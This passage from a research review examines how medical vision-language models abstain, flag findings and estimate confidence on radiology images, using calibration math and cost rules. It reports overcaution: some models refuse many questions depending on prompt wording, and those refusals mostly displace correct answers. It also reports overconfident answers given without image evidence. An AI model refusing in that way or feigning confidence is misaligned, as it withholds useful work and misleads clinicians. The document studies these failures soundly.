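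Flash-Lite's accuracy fell the most when the key area was hidden, by 49.5 points. Its accuracy can't have exceeded 100% with the area visible, so it was at most 50.5% with the area hidden. The model therefore answered at least 49.5% of the questions whose evidence the researchers had removed. The same arithmetic gives a minimum of 23% for Claude Opus 4.7. The true rates are probably higher, since neither model is likely to have been perfect with the key area visible.

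Models seem to detect a gap more readily when the whole image is missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 65.9% of the ordinary questions right with the image and 9.1% without it. Random guessing among five options would score about 20%, so Sonnet probably chose the option to decline much of the time. HuatuoGPT-Vision, a model with medical training, scored 20.6% without an image, about what guessing would produce.

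The radiologists sorted the cases into five tiers by how much harm a mistake could do, and the researchers report that most models' failure rates rose steadily with risk. Claude Opus 4.7 failed on 28.4% of false assumptions in the most dangerous tier, compared with 22.0% overall. In one of the researchers' own examples, however, GPT-4o's rate fell from 75.6% in the fourth tier to 68.9% in the fifth.

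The test was easier than work on a real ward in two ways. Every question included the safe response as an option, whereas a doctor who asks "Is there a pneumothorax?" doesn't list "the image is inadequate" among the choices. A grey rectangle is also easier to spot than an image that ends a few centimetres too low. But the test was harder in another way, because the models had to reply with a single letter and no written reasoning. Only one radiologist provided the human comparison, so another radiologist's figure could differ somewhat from 5.8%.

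### Refusals that depend on the wording

If a model declines because it is unsure, its refusals should fall mainly on questions it would otherwise get wrong. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to check this for four small open models. Gemma and LLaVA are general models, and MedGemma and LLaVA-Med are versions of them with extra medical training. The researchers asked each model about brain tumours, pneumonia, skin cancer and breast cancer, using 100 images per disease, half of which showed the disease. They put each question in six ways, with and without the instruction to answer in one word.

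When asked for a one-word answer about chest X-rays, Gemma declined 1% of the time if it had to choose between "No Pneumonia" and "Pneumonia", and 84% of the time if asked whether the image contained pneumonia. MedGemma's rate was steady across these wordings, but across all four diseases it rose from 1% to 38% when the researchers dropped the one-word instruction. The researchers counted any reply that did not clearly commit to an answer as declining, including evenly balanced hedges.

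The last column of this table, calculated from their results, gives the share of committed answers that were right.

| Model and question | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, pneumonia, choice of two options | 52% | 47% | 1% | 53% |
| Gemma, pneumonia, direct question | 15% | 1% | 84% | 94% |
| MedGemma, all diseases, one word | 68% | 32% | 1% | 68% |
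| MedGemma, all diseases, free reply | 36% | 27% | 38% | 57% |
| LLaVA, all diseases, one word | 58% | 42% | 0% | 58% |
| LLaVA, all diseases, free reply | 17% | 11% | 72% | 61% |

On the direct question, Gemma seems to have declined the X-rays it was likely to get wrong. It answered for only 16 of the 100 X-rays but got 15 right, which would be very unlikely if it were still right only about half of the time. MedGemma's refusals mostly replaced right answers instead of wrong ones. When it was free to decline, its share of right answers fell by 32 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by only five. LLaVA declined nearly three-quarters of the questions, and its remaining answers were hardly more reliable than when it wasn't free to decline.

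McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to safety-oriented replies that the one-word format suppresses. If so, these are closer to policy refusals than to admissions of a gap, and they would be of little use to a hospital. If a radiologist reviewed only the cases MedGemma declined, the radiologist would have more work, and most of the model's errors would still go through as answers.

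LLaVA-Med never declined to answer, even when it had nothing useful to offer. With the one-word instruction, it was right on exactly half of the chest X-rays under all six wordings. The detailed scores imply that it cleared all 100 patients when it had to choose between two options, and called all of them abnormal or ill when asked any other way.

All four models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may well be steadier. Moon found a similar effect in text questions, using 12 versions of four small open models. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. After Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. In that format, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made them decline more often, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. The explicit option to abstain changed how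 often the models declined, while the penalty for an error had almost no effect.

A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a model can identify the questions it can't answer reliably. The same caution applies to RadLE 2.0, because some models might have answered "I don't know" more or less often if the option had been offered differently.

### Disclaimers and terms of use

The fall in general disclaimers was probably smaller than *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* reports. The study covers models released up to early 2025. The researchers submitted 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin images to each model three times, with questions such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" They counted statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, but did not count advice to see a doctor.

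The published average disclaimer rate for 2025, about 1%, looks too low. The researchers report no disclaimers from GPT-4.5 or Grok 3 and a rate of about 1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Gemini 2.0 Flash included a disclaimer for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images. A simple average across the four models is about 10%. The same calculation for 2023 gives 20%, close to the published figure, so the 2025 average seems to leave Gemini out. By this calculation, the disclaimer rate roughly halved from 2023 to 2025, and nearly all the 2025 disclaimers came from Gemini.

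None of those models is current, and the researchers used programming interfaces, where a developer may show fewer warnings than in a consumer app. The study also found that disclaimers became rarer as models became more accurate at diagnosis, which may be its more lasting finding.

Terms of use are also a poor guide to what a model can read. OpenAI bars customers from analysing medical images with ChatGPT for Healthcare, yet its GPT-5.6 Sol Pro model was among the top scorers on RadLE 2.0.

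### One diagnosis per image

Almost all of this evidence concerns single answers to single questions. RadLE 2.0 requires one diagnosis and one confidence rating per case, so a model that answers "I don't know" defers on the whole image. On the breathless patient's X-ray, a model could earn points for a confident "right pleural effusion" without mentioning the lung tips, and it would earn nothing extra if it also flagged the possible pneumothorax.

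McLaughlin and colleagues ask narrower questions, each about one disease, but never about two findings on the same image. Their results don't show whether a model that declines a question about pneumonia could still judge an effusion on the same X-ray or would decline every question about it.

The greyed-out images in *MedVIGIL* come closest to testing a partial answer, because they hide the evidence for one finding and leave the rest of the picture intact. But the question is always about the hidden part. Also asking about the effusion when the lung tips are hidden would show whether a model can decline to assess one finding and still assess the other.

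## Can a model tell which of its findings are reliable?

A system that answers on some findings and flags the others needs an estimate of how reliable each finding is. Researchers derive this estimate from a classifier's probabilities, agreement among repeated reports, signals inside the model, or the model's stated confidence. All four are somewhat informative, but the best-tested method works better on whole reports than on single sentences. The estimates can also stay high when the image lacks the evidence for a finding, as with the breathless patient's lung tips.

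### Calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group findings by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero.

A good estimate also needs discrimination, which means that right findings get higher scores than wrong ones. Researchers measure it with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right finding has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

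A model can be well calibrated and still be poor at telling its correct findings from its wrong ones. If it gets 70% of its findings right and attaches "70%" to every one, its ECE is zero, but the scores don't help anyone choose which findings to flag. *Just how sure are you?* found something close to this when it tested SteerConf, a method that prompts a model several times and pools the answers. On one set of medical questions, SteerConf had an ECE of only 0.050 but an AUROC of 0.693. The researchers' own method had a worse ECE of 0.184 but a much better AUROC of 0.926, which makes it more useful for flagging. Developers can often repair calibration by rescaling the scores, but rescaling doesn't change their order, so it doesn't improve the AUROC.

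### Entropy

A classifier gives each disease on its list a probability *p*. Entropy turns *p* into a measure of how undecided the classifier is:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

| Probability *p* | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 |

A probability of 0.1 gives the same entropy as 0.9, because 0.1 favours "absent" as strongly as 0.9 favours "present". Entropy takes almost no computation and provides a value for every disease on the list in every image.

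Entropy can be low even when a classifier is wrong. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.99 to each finding in a group, but only 80% of them are right. The entropy for each finding is 0.08 bits, whereas a calibrated probability of 0.8 would give 0.72 bits.

This problem seems to be worse in models that produce text. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.139 for a reference model that uses only the image, and 0.254 to 0.505 for systems built on language models.

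Entropy is also harder to interpret in text. A language model chooses each word, or piece of a word, from a large vocabulary, and researchers can average the entropy of those choices over a whole answer. But if the model gives "effusion" and "fluid" similar probabilities, the entropy of that choice is high even though the uncertainty is only about wording. Comparing the meanings of several complete reports avoids this problem.

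### Agreement among repeated reports

Models that write reports usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) uses this randomness to test each sentence of a report. The model first writes one report at a low temperature, which keeps it close to its most likely wording, and then several more about the same X-ray at a higher temperature. GPT-4 counts how many of the later reports support each sentence of the first, and the method flags sentences with too little support. If the image clearly shows an effusion, most of the reports should mention it, whereas an invented finding should appear in only some of them.

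RadFlag caught 28% of the "hallucinated" sentences written by a report-writing model called MedVersa. A sentence counted as hallucinated if the radiologist's own report did not fully support it. Of the sentences RadFlag flagged, 73% were hallucinated. Suppose a model writes 100 sentences and 40 are hallucinated, roughly the rate that Zhang and colleagues give for good models of the time. RadFlag would flag about 15 sentences, 11 of them hallucinated. The other 29 hallucinations would be among the 85 unflagged sentences, an error rate of 34%, compared with 40% for all 100 sentences.

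RadFlag was more useful for sorting whole reports. It flagged 57 of 208, and these averaged 4.2 hallucinations each, against 1.9 in the rest.

RadFlag worked well on bones and on devices such as tubes, but on the lungs, the heart region and the pleura (the lining around the lungs, where effusions and pneumothoraces occur), it flagged similar numbers of correct and hallucinated sentences. All of the breathless patient's findings fall in those areas. RadFlag also counts a normal finding as supported unless another report contradicts it, because radiologists often leave normal findings out. "No pneumothorax" would therefore pass even if no other report mentioned a pneumothorax.

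Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, compared facts instead of sentences. They used RadGraph, software that extracts items such as "effusion, definitely present" from a report. For a sentence *s* and *T* sampled reports, the uncertainty is

*U*(*s*) = (1/*T*) × Σ (1 − share of the facts in *s* that also appear in sample *t*)

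where the sum runs over all the samples. Suppose a sentence contains two facts. If six of ten samples include both and four include only one, its uncertainty is (6 × 0 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.2.

In a test that sampled ten reports per X-ray, the most uncertain sentence in a report was the least accurate 82.9% of the time, but the least uncertain sentence was the most accurate only 59.1% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to confident hallucinations, which are false statements that the model repeats from sample to sample. Disagreement between samples is therefore a more reliable sign that a sentence is inaccurate than agreement is that it is accurate.

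For whole reports, a similar measure of disagreement had a correlation of −0.53 with factual quality, where −1 would be ideal. Two measures based on entropy had weaker correlations of −0.33 and −0.36. But among X-rays with a pneumothorax, the correlation for disagreement was only −0.08, which is almost no relationship. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model was trained on too few cases, since only about 1% of its training examples showed a pneumothorax.

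A model can also compare its answers from different views of the same image. In *EVADE* (Raiaan and Fahad, 2026), a small open model that is unsure of its answer picks a region, zooms in and answers again. If the two answers agree with enough confidence, the system gives that answer. If they differ, it tries once more with both views, and it abstains if it is still unsure. The method reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on all three sets of medical questions, in the best case from 0.317 to 0.173.

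The closer look contributed little, however, because zooming in on a random region worked about as well. On two of the three sets, the answers that the system kept were right slightly less often than when the model answered every question. On SLAKE, the system answered 85% of the questions and got 66.9% of those right, compared with 70.7% when the model answered all of them.

### Signals inside the model

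Writing ten reports takes about ten times as much computation as writing one. Using internal signals takes less computation, because the model already produces them while it writes.

Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, describe a confidence score of this kind for a radiology model from the company Harrison.ai. It relies largely on attention, the mechanism by which the model gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. Several attention "heads" do this in parallel. The score combines three signals:

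- how widely attention is spread, measured by its entropy
- how much the heads disagree
- how erratically the size of the model's internal representation changes from layer to layer

The uncertainty *U* is a weighted sum of the three, and the confidence is 1 − *U*, which the software also displays as high, medium or low. The calculation corrects for "attention sinks", pieces of the input that draw a lot of attention whatever they contain. Sinks make attention look focused and so inflate the confidence.

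Mall and colleagues call the result a "relative trust indicator, not a calibrated probability". They have not yet measured how reliable it is, and their examples give reason for caution. Before correction, the score was 0.81 for a report of a lung mass, 0.82 to 0.84 for answers about a broken ankle, and 0.76 for a question about Wilhelm Röntgen's X-ray of a hand from the 1890s. The drop is in the right direction but small for such an unusual image. In another test, the team used an image generator to make a fake chest X-ray with an apple inside. The model identified the apple as a breast prosthesis and stayed highly confident when challenged.

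A more basic problem for partial answers is that each answer gets only one score, because the software reads all three signals at the answer's last word. The report of the lung mass also listed no effusion and a normal-looking heart, and all of these findings shared the same score of 0.81. A developer would have to ask about each finding separately to get separate scores.

The model's internal activity contains information about individual findings. Mall and colleagues tested whether a simple calculation on that activity could separate X-rays that show a finding from those that don't. The AUROC was 0.965 for a breathing tube, 0.797 for a pneumothorax and 0.776 for an effusion. These figures measure how well the model represents a finding, not whether its answer is right, and the confidence score does not use them.

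Heatmaps of a model's attention can't replace a confidence score. On one set of chest X-rays, a model attended to the correct area in 90.2% of cases but answered correctly in only 61.2%.

### Asking for confidence

The most direct way to get a confidence rating is to ask the model for one, as RadLE 2.0 does. Without special training, models tend to give high ratings to nearly everything. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), language models checked reports for mistakes and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, mostly answering 5. The researchers suspected that the instruction to act as a radiologist inflated the ratings, but changing it did not solve the problem.

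A model that hasn't been trained to estimate its confidence can even be less accurate on the answers it is most confident in. When Raiaan and Fahad had their model answer only the SLAKE questions on which it was most confident, it answered 46% of them and its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 59.6%. Asking the model to check its own answers raised the expected calibration error (ECE) to about 0.5 on all three sets of questions.

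In one prompt, *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) asks the model to give separate ratings for what it saw in the image and for its reasoning. In principle, this could distinguish a poor image from a difficult diagnosis, which call for different flags. But the researchers merge the ratings into a single number, which loses the distinction.

Hedged wording is a different kind of signal. In *UR2-MLLM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on phrases such as "may" and "could be" from radiologists' reports, then taught it to look again at the relevant part of the X-ray. This teaches the model where radiologists tend to have doubts, so a finding that is easy for them but hard for the model would get no hedge.

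### Rewarding honest confidence

*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, published in March 2026, describes ConRad, a method that trains a model to estimate its own reliability. The researchers had MedGemma write the findings for a set of chest X-rays and then give a whole-number confidence score from 0 to 10. In a second version, MedGemma gave a score after every sentence.

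ConRad uses reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs for the same X-rays, a formula gives each one a reward, and training makes the outputs with higher rewards more likely. The researchers applied this training only to the confidence numbers, so that the model would not change what it reports to make its confidence easier to get right.

The reward compares the stated confidence *p*, rescaled to between 0 and 1, with a measure of correctness *s*:

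*R* = *λ* [*s* ln *p* + (1 − *s*) ln (1 − *p*)]

Here *λ* is a scaling factor of 100. For a single sentence, *s* is 1 if the radiologist's report supports it and 0 if not. For a whole report, *s* is its GREEN score, an automatic rating from 0 to 1 based on matching findings and clinically significant errors. The researchers replace confidences of exactly 0 and 1 with values just inside those limits because the logarithm of zero is infinitely negative.

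This formula is the logarithmic scoring rule, and a short proof shows that it rewards honesty. Suppose a sentence has a probability *q* of being right. Leaving out *λ*, the average reward for stating *p* is

*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln (1 − *p*)

Its slope as *p* changes is

*q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) = (*q* − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

The average reward rises with *p* when *p* is below *q* and falls when *p* is above it, so its only peak is at *p* = *q*. If *q* is 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of −0.67, while stating 0.9 gives −0.98.

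Some plausible rules lack this property. Suppose the reward were *p*, the model's stated confidence, for a right sentence and 1 − *p* for a wrong one. If the sentence's chance of being right, *q*, were 0.6, a model that honestly reported 0.6 would earn 0.52 on average, but one that claimed certainty would earn 0.60, so training would encourage overconfidence.

The proof shows the best strategy, but the model still needs some way to recognise which sentences are likely to be wrong. Without one, its best strategy is to give its average accuracy as its confidence in every sentence. Those confidence scores would be well calibrated but useless for flagging likely errors, so the results need to include a measure of discrimination as well as the expected calibration error (ECE).

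For whole reports, the researchers measured how closely confidence tracked the GREEN score:

| Source of the confidence score | ECE | Correlation with GREEN |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model | 0.642 | 0.136 |
| Average probability of the report's words | 0.531 | 0.340 |
| Agreement among sampled reports | 0.436 | 0.333 |
| Asking the model whether its report is true | 0.399 | 0.166 |
| Standard supervised training | 0.206 | 0.160 |
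| Small network trained on internal signals | 0.121 | 0.372 |
| ConRad | 0.106 | 0.431 |

The untrained model's reports had an average GREEN score of 0.257, so an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.642 implies that its confidence averaged about 0.9. Supervised training, which taught the model to copy the correct scores, removed most of the calibration error but hardly improved the correlation between confidence and score. It therefore seems mainly to have lowered confidence on all reports. ConRad also got better at telling good reports from bad ones. The network trained on internal signals did nearly as well as ConRad, which suggests that the model already contained much of the information needed to judge its reports.

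ConRad's calibration carried over to chest X-rays from a different collection, where its expected calibration error was 0.034, compared with 0.310 for the untrained model. Its confidence scores agreed less well with human judgement. Three clinicians rated every sentence in 50 reports, and the rank correlation between their average ratings and ConRad's confidence was 0.268. The AUROC for identifying reports in which most raters accepted every sentence was 0.610. The researchers describe the scores as well aligned with clinicians' judgement, which seems too strong, although the untrained model did no better than chance.

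A whole-report score is also easy to misread. A confidence of 0.3 means a predicted GREEN score of 0.3, not a 30% chance that the report is free of errors.

### Why single sentences are harder

Partial answers depend more on the sentence version, but its results were worse. ConRad reduced the ECE for sentences from 0.438 to 0.239 and raised the AUROC from 0.558 to 0.633. An AUROC of 0.633 means that a randomly chosen right sentence would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 63% of the time, counting ties as half.

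Averaging probably explains part of the gap. Suppose a report contains ten findings, each with an independent 70% chance of being right. About seven times in ten, between 60% and 80% of them will be right, so a forecast of 70% for the whole report will usually be close. For a single finding, which is either right or wrong, the same forecast misses by 30 or 70 points. This makes the training reward much noisier for a sentence than for a whole report. ConRad's sentence version also trained on 1,500 examples instead of 3,000.

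The clues that a whole report will be poor may also differ from the clues that a particular sentence is wrong. A blurred X-ray, or one showing many tubes, suggests that the whole report will be poor but doesn't show which sentence is wrong.

Labels are also less reliable for single sentences than for whole reports, because radiologists leave out many true findings. A correct remark about an old rib fracture counts as an error if the radiologist did not mention it. Such mismatches partly cancel out over a whole report, but each one gives a single sentence the wrong label.

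Even if every sentence were scored perfectly, some findings would not get their own score. For example, "No effusion or pneumothorax" contains two findings but gets one score. In the breathless patient's image, the effusion is obvious but the lung tips are missing, so the two findings call for different responses.

### High confidence without evidence

If a model's confidence depends on the image, it should fall when the image is missing. Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) tested this on four small open models in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*. They asked for the BI-RADS category of a mammogram, then replaced it with an unrelated photograph or a blank grey image, or left it out. Every question included the option "None of the above", which was the right answer whenever there was no usable mammogram.

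| Model | Chose "None of the above" with the real mammogram | Chose it without a usable mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0% | 0% |
| Lingshu-7B | 0% | 21% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 63% | 92% |
| InternVL3-8B | 14% | 91% |

MedGemma still chose a category when it had no usable mammogram, with an average confidence of about 95 out of 100. Qwen often declined to answer when it should have, but it also declined to classify most of the real mammograms. InternVL responded best to the loss of the image. But when it declined with no image at all, its stated confidence in "None of the above" was close to zero, so a system that used only that number would have discarded a correct response.

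None of these models beat the accuracy of always choosing the most common category, so the results may not carry over to stronger models. But Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026), in *Conviction Without Evidence*, found a related failure in a leading commercial-scale model, which they do not name. They gave it 60 questions from Italy's state examination for doctors and replaced each medical image with a white rectangle. The model noted the missing image in 35 cases, but in 29 of those it still gave a confident answer. Many of its answers were right because the written case description was enough to work out the diagnosis. A doctor would be wrong to treat such an answer as independent confirmation from the image.

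Challenging the model does not reveal whether it used the image. When Felizzi and colleagues asked it whether it was sure and told it to reconsider carefully, it changed 62.5% of its answers with the real image and 51.8% with the blank one. If sticking to an answer were a sign that the model had used the image, it should have changed more of its answers with the blank image. This undermines one of Harrison.ai's examples, in which the radiology model's confidence held at about 0.8 when a user questioned the size of the lung mass. Mall and colleagues took the steady confidence as a sign that the model's certainty was genuine.

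Models may even be more confident in answers that don't depend on the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* compared correct answers that changed when the researchers covered the relevant part of the X-ray with correct answers that didn't. Every model that used the image was less confident, on average, in the answers that changed. Average confidence in wrong answers ranged from 80.7% to 98.0% across models.

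Training can reduce the problem. The method in *Just how sure are you?* shows the model each question with the real image and with a black one, and rewards it when its confidence falls as much as its accuracy does. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones by confidence was 0.926 on the kind of questions used in training, 0.640 on a second set and 0.514 on a third, much harder set. The model got only about a quarter of the third set right, and no other method in the comparison could separate right answers from wrong ones on that set either.

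### Overconfidence after reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This often improves accuracy, but Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found that it spoils confidence scores based on the probability of the answer's words. The written reasoning usually contains an answer already, so the words of the final answer are highly probable whether or not the answer is right.

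One ratio measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It is 1 if discarding the least confident answers removes errors as efficiently as possible, and 0 if it works no better than discarding answers at random. On a set of visual mathematics problems, a version of the Qwen3-VL model trained to reason got 80% right, compared with 64% for the standard version, but its ratio was only 0.01, compared with 0.43.

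Welch and colleagues tested their explanation on another set of questions by hiding every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recalculating the probabilities. The ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the model's 0.50 without any reasoning. Hiding the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21.

Agreement among ten sampled answers held up much better. On the mathematics problems, its ratio rose from 0.35 for the standard model to 0.77 for the reasoning model, but it fell on a task of identifying cat and dog breeds. None of these images were medical. If the result carries over to medical images, sampling would be a safer choice than word probabilities for a radiology model that reasons, though it requires more computation.

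### Findings that get no score

The sentence-level methods score only what the model has written. Suppose the draft for the breathless patient reads "Right pleural effusion", with a confidence of 95%. The possible pneumothorax would have no score because the draft doesn't mention it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method checks whether the statements in a report are accurate but ignores what the report leaves out. ConRad's sentence scores have the same limitation. Its whole-report score can partly reflect omissions, since the GREEN score falls when a report leaves out findings, but does not identify what is missing.

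A classifier does better here because it produces a probability for every disease on its list, whatever the image shows, but it gives none for diseases outside the list.

Sampled reports could also reveal some omissions. If four of ten samples mention a shadow behind the heart and the main report does not, the shadow should probably be flagged. RadFlag and semantic consistency both start from the sentences in the main report, so they would miss those four mentions. Comparing samples cannot reveal a finding that none of them mentions.

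## How should a system choose between answering, flagging and handing over the whole image?

A system should usually decide one finding at a time, by weighing the expected harm of a wrong answer against the time it takes a person to review the finding. Handing over the whole image is better when the image is unusable, when the answer is a claim about the whole image, such as "normal", or when a radiologist who has already opened the image can check the other findings with almost no extra effort. These choices all depend on thresholds, which can fail at one hospital even if they work at another.

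### The cost rule for one finding

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should withhold an answer. Suppose a finding has probability *p* of being present. A miss carries a penalty of 50, a false alarm 5, and a flag 1, which accounts for the radiologist's time and the delay. Only the ratios between these penalties matter.

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Report the finding as absent | 50*p* |
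| Report the finding as present | 5(1 − *p*) |
| Flag it | 1 |

Flagging has a lower expected loss than reporting "absent" when 50*p* is more than 1, which means *p* is above 0.02. It has a lower expected loss than reporting "present" when 5(1 − *p*) is more than 1, which means *p* is below 0.8. The system should therefore flag the finding when *p* is between 0.02 and 0.8.

For the breathless patient, a classifier might give the effusion a probability of 0.97. Reporting it as present has an expected loss of 0.15, so the system should answer. If pneumonia behind the heart has a probability of 0.4, the expected loss is 20 for reporting it as absent and 3 for reporting it as present, so the system should flag it.

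The band is lopsided because the penalty for a miss is ten times the penalty for a false alarm. The system needs 98% confidence to report "absent", but only 80% to report "present". The band is symmetrical when both errors have the same penalty. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives this version of Chow's rule, in which each error has a penalty of 1, a flag has a penalty of *c*, and the classifier withholds its answer when *p* is between *c* and 1 − *c*.

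Entropy is symmetrical too, so a single entropy limit cannot produce a lopsided band. A finding with a probability of 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits and one with a probability of 0.85 has 0.61 bits, so an entropy limit would flag the second before the first. With the costs above, the system should flag the first and answer the second.

If the penalty is *M* for a miss, *F* for a false alarm and *c* for a flag, the band runs from *c*/*M* to 1 − *c*/*F*. In this example, the band disappears when *c* is above about 4.5, which could happen on a night when nobody is free to look at flagged findings. The band also differs between findings. If the penalty is 2 for either missing a healed rib fracture or reporting one wrongly, flagging at a penalty of 1 is never better than answering, so a system that used the pneumothorax thresholds for rib fractures would waste the radiologist's time.

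The calculation assumes that the radiologist judges every flagged finding correctly. If the radiologist instead misses the disease in one in ten of the flagged cases that have it, a flag costs 1 + 5*p* on average. The lower limit hardly changes, but the upper limit falls from 0.8 to 0.4. At a probability of 0.6, reporting "present" would cost 2 on average and flagging would cost 4.

Chow's rule also needs correct probabilities, which nobody has in practice, according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018). *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Errors matter most at the lower limit. If a classifier gives a probability of 0.01 to a group of patients of whom 5% have the disease, the system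 will clear all of them at an average cost of 2.5 per patient, compared with 1 for a flag. The missing lung tips could cause this error, because a classifier that detects no leaked air may give pneumothorax a very low probability. The system therefore needs to check that the image shows the relevant anatomy before it applies the rule.

Few hospitals could say whether missing a pneumothorax is as bad as 50 unnecessary flags. *MOBA* (2019) lists the need to know how bad each outcome is among the drawbacks of the rule and similar ones. One alternative, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyses, is to set a maximum error rate for the answers and then answer as many cases as possible. Another is to cap the share of flags and minimise the harm from errors within that cap, which might suit a department with a fixed number of reading hours. Both alternatives still require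 a value judgement. For example, a 5% limit on all errors treats a missed pneumothorax and a false alarm as equally bad, so the hospital would still need separate limits for the two.

### Ten findings on one image

Suppose a system checks ten findings and is uncertain about each of them 5% of the time, independently of the others. About 60% of images (0.95¹⁰) will have no uncertain findings. If the system refuses every image with an uncertain finding, it will refuse the other 40%. On average, a refused image has only 1.2 uncertain findings, so refusing it discards nearly nine usable answers. Flagging only the uncertain findings would keep 95% of the answers.

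Under the same assumptions, a tool refuses more images as the number of findings it covers grows. One that covered 100 findings, as Aidoc's First Read does, would refuse more than 99% of images.

Uncertain findings tend to occur together, because a blurred X-ray makes many findings uncertain at once. This clustering reduces the loss. Suppose 4% of images are poor, and the system is uncertain about each finding on them 80% of the time. To keep the overall rate at 5%, it must be uncertain about each finding on the good images 1.9% of the time. Refusing every image with an uncertain finding then loses about 21% of images, instead of the 40% it would lose if the findings were independent. If all ten findings were always uncertain together, the loss would be 5%, and flagging would have no advantage. If no two were ever uncertain on the same image, the loss would be 50%.

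*Reliable Multilabel Classification* (Nguyen and Hüllermeier, 2019) shows that a system can decide on findings separately, using only each finding's own probability, if the total loss is the sum of the losses from individual errors plus a penalty that depends only on the number of flags. The system ranks the findings by the expected loss from answering them, then works out how many to flag, starting with the highest.

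Nguyen and Hüllermeier suggest that each extra flag may add less to the penalty than the one before. This is plausible in radiology, where opening an image and reading the request takes time but a second look at the same image may take seconds. Suppose the X-ray raises three questions. Answering carries an average penalty of 0.15 for the effusion, 3 for pneumonia and 0.5 for a lung nodule, which has a probability of 0.01. The first flag carries a penalty of 1, and the table shows the total penalty for three possible penalties for each further flag.

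| Findings flagged | Further flags cost 1 | Further flags cost 0.2 | Further flags cost 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.65 |
| Pneumonia | **1.65** | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Pneumonia and nodule | 2.15 | **1.35** | 1.25 |
| All three | 3.00 | 1.40 | **1.20** |

As the penalty for each further flag falls, the best choice moves from one flag to two and then to handing over the whole image. A radiologist who will read the entire X-ray anyway gains little from a system that flags only one finding. But the table leaves out the value of telling the ward about the effusion while it waits. At night, that value could be much greater than the 0.05 difference between the last two options.

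### Withholding single findings on chest X-rays

*AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a direct test of this approach that *Scientific Reports* published in 2026. The researchers used a standard image classifier to look for several findings in three public collections of chest X-rays. The classifier withheld its answer on any finding whose entropy was above a tuned limit. On the NIH collection, its balanced error fell by 25% to 36% when it answered 70% of the findings. Balanced error is 1 minus balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

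Yesil reports an absolute gain in balanced accuracy of 0.07 to 0.09 across the four findings, but the research team's own page for a June revision, ApartsinProjects' *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms (R3)* (2026), gives 0.04 to 0.09. The relative figure fits Yesil's range better. A gain of 0.07 is a quarter of a starting error of 0.28, but a gain of 0.04 would be a quarter only if the starting error were 0.16, which would be surprisingly low for this classifier. If the June range is right, the error for at least one finding probably fell by less than a quarter.

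Even with Yesil's figures, the classifier's balanced error on the findings it still answered was probably around 0.16 to 0.21. Flagging 30% of findings made the remaining answers more accurate, but not reliable. The team reports on its page that the benefit also held on the other two collections, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, and when the researchers trained the model on some collections and tested it on another.

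An earlier version of the work was much less encouraging. Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, measured the AUROC for telling X-rays with each disease from those without it. Flagging lowered the AUROC in four of the 12 combinations of finding and collection. Three of the four were in the NIH collection:

| Finding (NIH collection) | Share withheld | AUROC, all cases | AUROC, answered cases |
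|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 25% | 0.687 | 0.709 |
| Effusion | 46% | 0.809 | 0.786 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lung tissue) | 29% | 0.691 | 0.679 |
| Consolidation (airspaces filled with fluid or pus) | 43% | 0.733 | 0.680 |

Aperstein and colleagues also report that entropy-based flagging raised the average AUROC from 0.79 to 0.83 in a separate comparison. But the four values they list for flagging average only 0.80, so the improvement was only about 0.01.

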